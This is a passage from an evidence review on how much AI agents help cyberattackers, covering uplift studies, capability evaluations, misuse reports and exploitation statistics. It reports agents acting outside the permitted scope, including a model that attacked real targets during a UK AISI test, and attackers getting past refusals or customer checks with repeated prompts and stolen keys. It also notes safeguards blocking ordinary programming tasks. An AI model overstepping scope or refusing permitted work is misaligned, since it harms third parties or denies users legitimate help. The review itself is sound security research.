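The result was also out of date when RAND published it in May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no real knowledge of security, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

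In the first study, most people failed the challenges despite having a chatbot and up to eight hours. By April 2026, anyone who could install an agent could probably have completed them. But the researchers ran the agent themselves and did not test novices again. The target systems were also passive, with nobody trying to detect and stop the attack.

More experienced people benefit too. In *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 40 people did eight hours of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers matched them in pairs, mainly by experience, and let one person in each pair use Claude Code with a DeepSeek model. The researchers also ran the agent alone. More severe weaknesses earned more points.

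| | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Best score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. This is strong evidence that AI improved performance on this network, although the highest score came from someone without AI.

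On its own, the agent scored higher than the average person using it, but it never got past the outer part of the network, while most people using it did. Testing only the agent would therefore have underestimated how far an attacker could get with its help.

The people with AI made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted scope, compared with 8 by those without it, though four people made most of the 505. Similarly, a model attacked real targets during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

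### What models can do alone

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do in a test environment without human participants. The best-known recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that it performed significantly better than earlier models on simulated multi-step attacks.

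Some people suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the abilities of its model Mythos, so the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a vulnerability from exploiting one. An attacker who starts from nothing needs to do both.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index to measure how well models exploit vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had found the two models about equal, partly because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because several benchmarks were too easy to show a difference.

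The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded in the software of 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so people were searching much harder than before. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

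The experience of curl's maintainers supports this explanation. They had reportedly already checked their code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain in finding flaws is uncertain. It thinks the model's main advantages there are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

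Even a perfect capability score doesn't measure uplift, which depends on what the user could already do. UK AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on security tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. Success on such a task saves an expert 16 minutes, but it could give someone without the necessary skills a result they could never have produced alone. The estimate is conservative because UK AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task.

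### What attackers have done with AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described attackers shifting from using AI for productivity to deploying malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. Much of this was still experimental by May 2026, according to the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

The May report also describes the first case in which Google believes criminals used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw the software's maker didn't know about. They planned to use it against many targets, but Google worked with the maker to disrupt the plan. The flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom the program could trust, similar to the kind Chen and colleagues had expected better models to find.

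Google's evidence for AI involvement includes textbook-like explanations in the code and an invented severity score. These are good reasons to think a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code.

In Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

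Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of that rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the 832 aren't a random sample even of banned users. The risk score adds up the threat the person poses, the model's contribution and the possible impact, so an account can score fairly high without having harmed anyone.

Fewer than 2.5% of AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget's description of work by Anthropic and Verizon's data breach report team.

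Anthropic's September 2026 report describes more striking cases. A Russian espionage group had AI agents that automatically rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it, much as Chen and colleagues had feared. One French-speaking activist attacked European political organisations and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform. A Chinese-speaking group that searched for unknown flaws around the clock included two undergraduates.

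Anthropic concludes from such cases that attackers no longer need much skill to carry out sophisticated attacks. The cases show that people use models against real victims, which no laboratory test can show. But nobody knows what the activist would have achieved without Claude, so how much it helped is Anthropic's judgement. The company also describes these cases as its most notable, so they are weak evidence about typical misuse. It can't see what people do with other companies' models or with models they run on their own computers.

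### How many flaws attackers exploit

If models made exploitation much easier, we might expect attackers to exploit a larger share of known vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4% of the number recorded in the period, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

The number of attacks can grow even when the share falls. VulnCheck added 884 exploited vulnerabilities to its list in 2025, an average of 442 per half-year. It added 495 in the first half of 2026, 12% more than that average.

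The share of recorded flaws that are exploited is also a poor measure of danger because defenders affect it. According to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), recorded flaws were running more than 46% above the original forecast by mid-2026 because of AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting. When defenders find and report more flaws, the exploited share falls even if attackers exploit as many as before.

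VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) also examined 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from its programme for Mythos Preview, but only 126 had become published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those.

So defenders' AI discoveries haven't yet led to a wave of attacks. But the figures don't show how many of the 495 exploited flaws involved an attacker using AI, and they leave out attacks that need no software flaw. In one large set of thefts that Anthropic investigated, most break-ins began with stolen login details.

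### Is the uplift large or modest?

Some evidence suggests that code generation helps attackers only modestly. They mostly use models for familiar techniques, much AI-enabled malware is still experimental, and the share of flaws they exploit hasn't risen. The RAND trial found little significant benefit. Writing code may also not be the main obstacle for most criminals, who still have to choose victims, avoid arrest and turn stolen data into money.

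Familiar techniques can still do more harm if more people can use them, or if attackers can use them more often. Twice as many attackers, each attacking three times as many targets, would cause six times as many break-ins at the same success rate. Anthropic's cases also include criminals who used agents to search and sort stolen data, so models already help with more than writing code. The RAND trial tested chatbots, but the follow-up suggests that agents crossed an important threshold a few months later.

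The strongest evidence that code generation greatly helps attackers comes from Sperisen and colleagues and from Yu and colleagues, but both used test networks without active defenders. On a real network, an agent that makes hundreds of careless attempts may be easier to detect than a patient expert. The real cases in Anthropic's report show that some attacks still succeed, but not how many failed.

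The evidence that AI gives attackers modest help comes mostly from older models or from totals that also depend on many other things. A current agent probably already gives someone who can run it a lot of help in carrying out known kinds of attack. We don't know how much additional damage this has caused, because nobody has measured what attackers would have done without AI.

### Refusals and limits on access

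Refusals are more likely to slow people down than to stop them. In the RAND trial, half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. That delay might make a casual novice give up, but probably not a determined criminal.

Developers therefore add other controls. Khlaaf and colleagues proposed several of these in 2022, including usage limits, monitoring and checks on who the customers are. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic's most capable models now block clearly prohibited requests automatically. Security workers can apply to a verification programme to continue work that could help either attackers or defenders.

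The strictest control is to withhold the model. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip writes that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 trusted organisations, and argues that middle powers are losing access to a strategically important capability as a result. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5.5 was about four months behind Mythos Preview on the trend. Withholding a model may therefore give defenders a head start of only months.

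Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. That is consistent with the controls working, but the models were available for only part of that time, and the company can report only the misuse it detects.

Attackers can also get around checks on customers by stealing a customer's access. Anthropic describes criminals who stole AI access keys from companies they had broken into, then used those companies' accounts to run further attacks. The activist's month-long campaign relied entirely on stolen keys. Another group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but none worked.

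Stricter filters have a cost for everyone else. On LSCBench, Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of Claude Fable 5's attempts at ordinary programming tasks.

### The same skill serves defenders

To fix a flaw, a maintainer first has to find it, and often has to attack the program to confirm that the flaw is real. FALCON, for instance, makes generated code safer by attacking it. A system's owner and a thief can make the same request to test it, and the model usually can't check who has permission. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience and found that 95% had used language models for that work in the previous year. A model that refused all such requests would also deny help to these testers.

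VulnCheck thinks frontier models have so far been more likely to help defenders than attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Software producers can search their own code before release and run many searches at once. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone writes a fix and they install it. Sperisen and colleagues think it's reasonable to assume that unskilled people will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already.

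Attackers are also getting faster. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the median time between a vulnerability's publication and its appearance on VulnCheck's list of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a company that takes three months to install a fix would be too late for more than half of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit.
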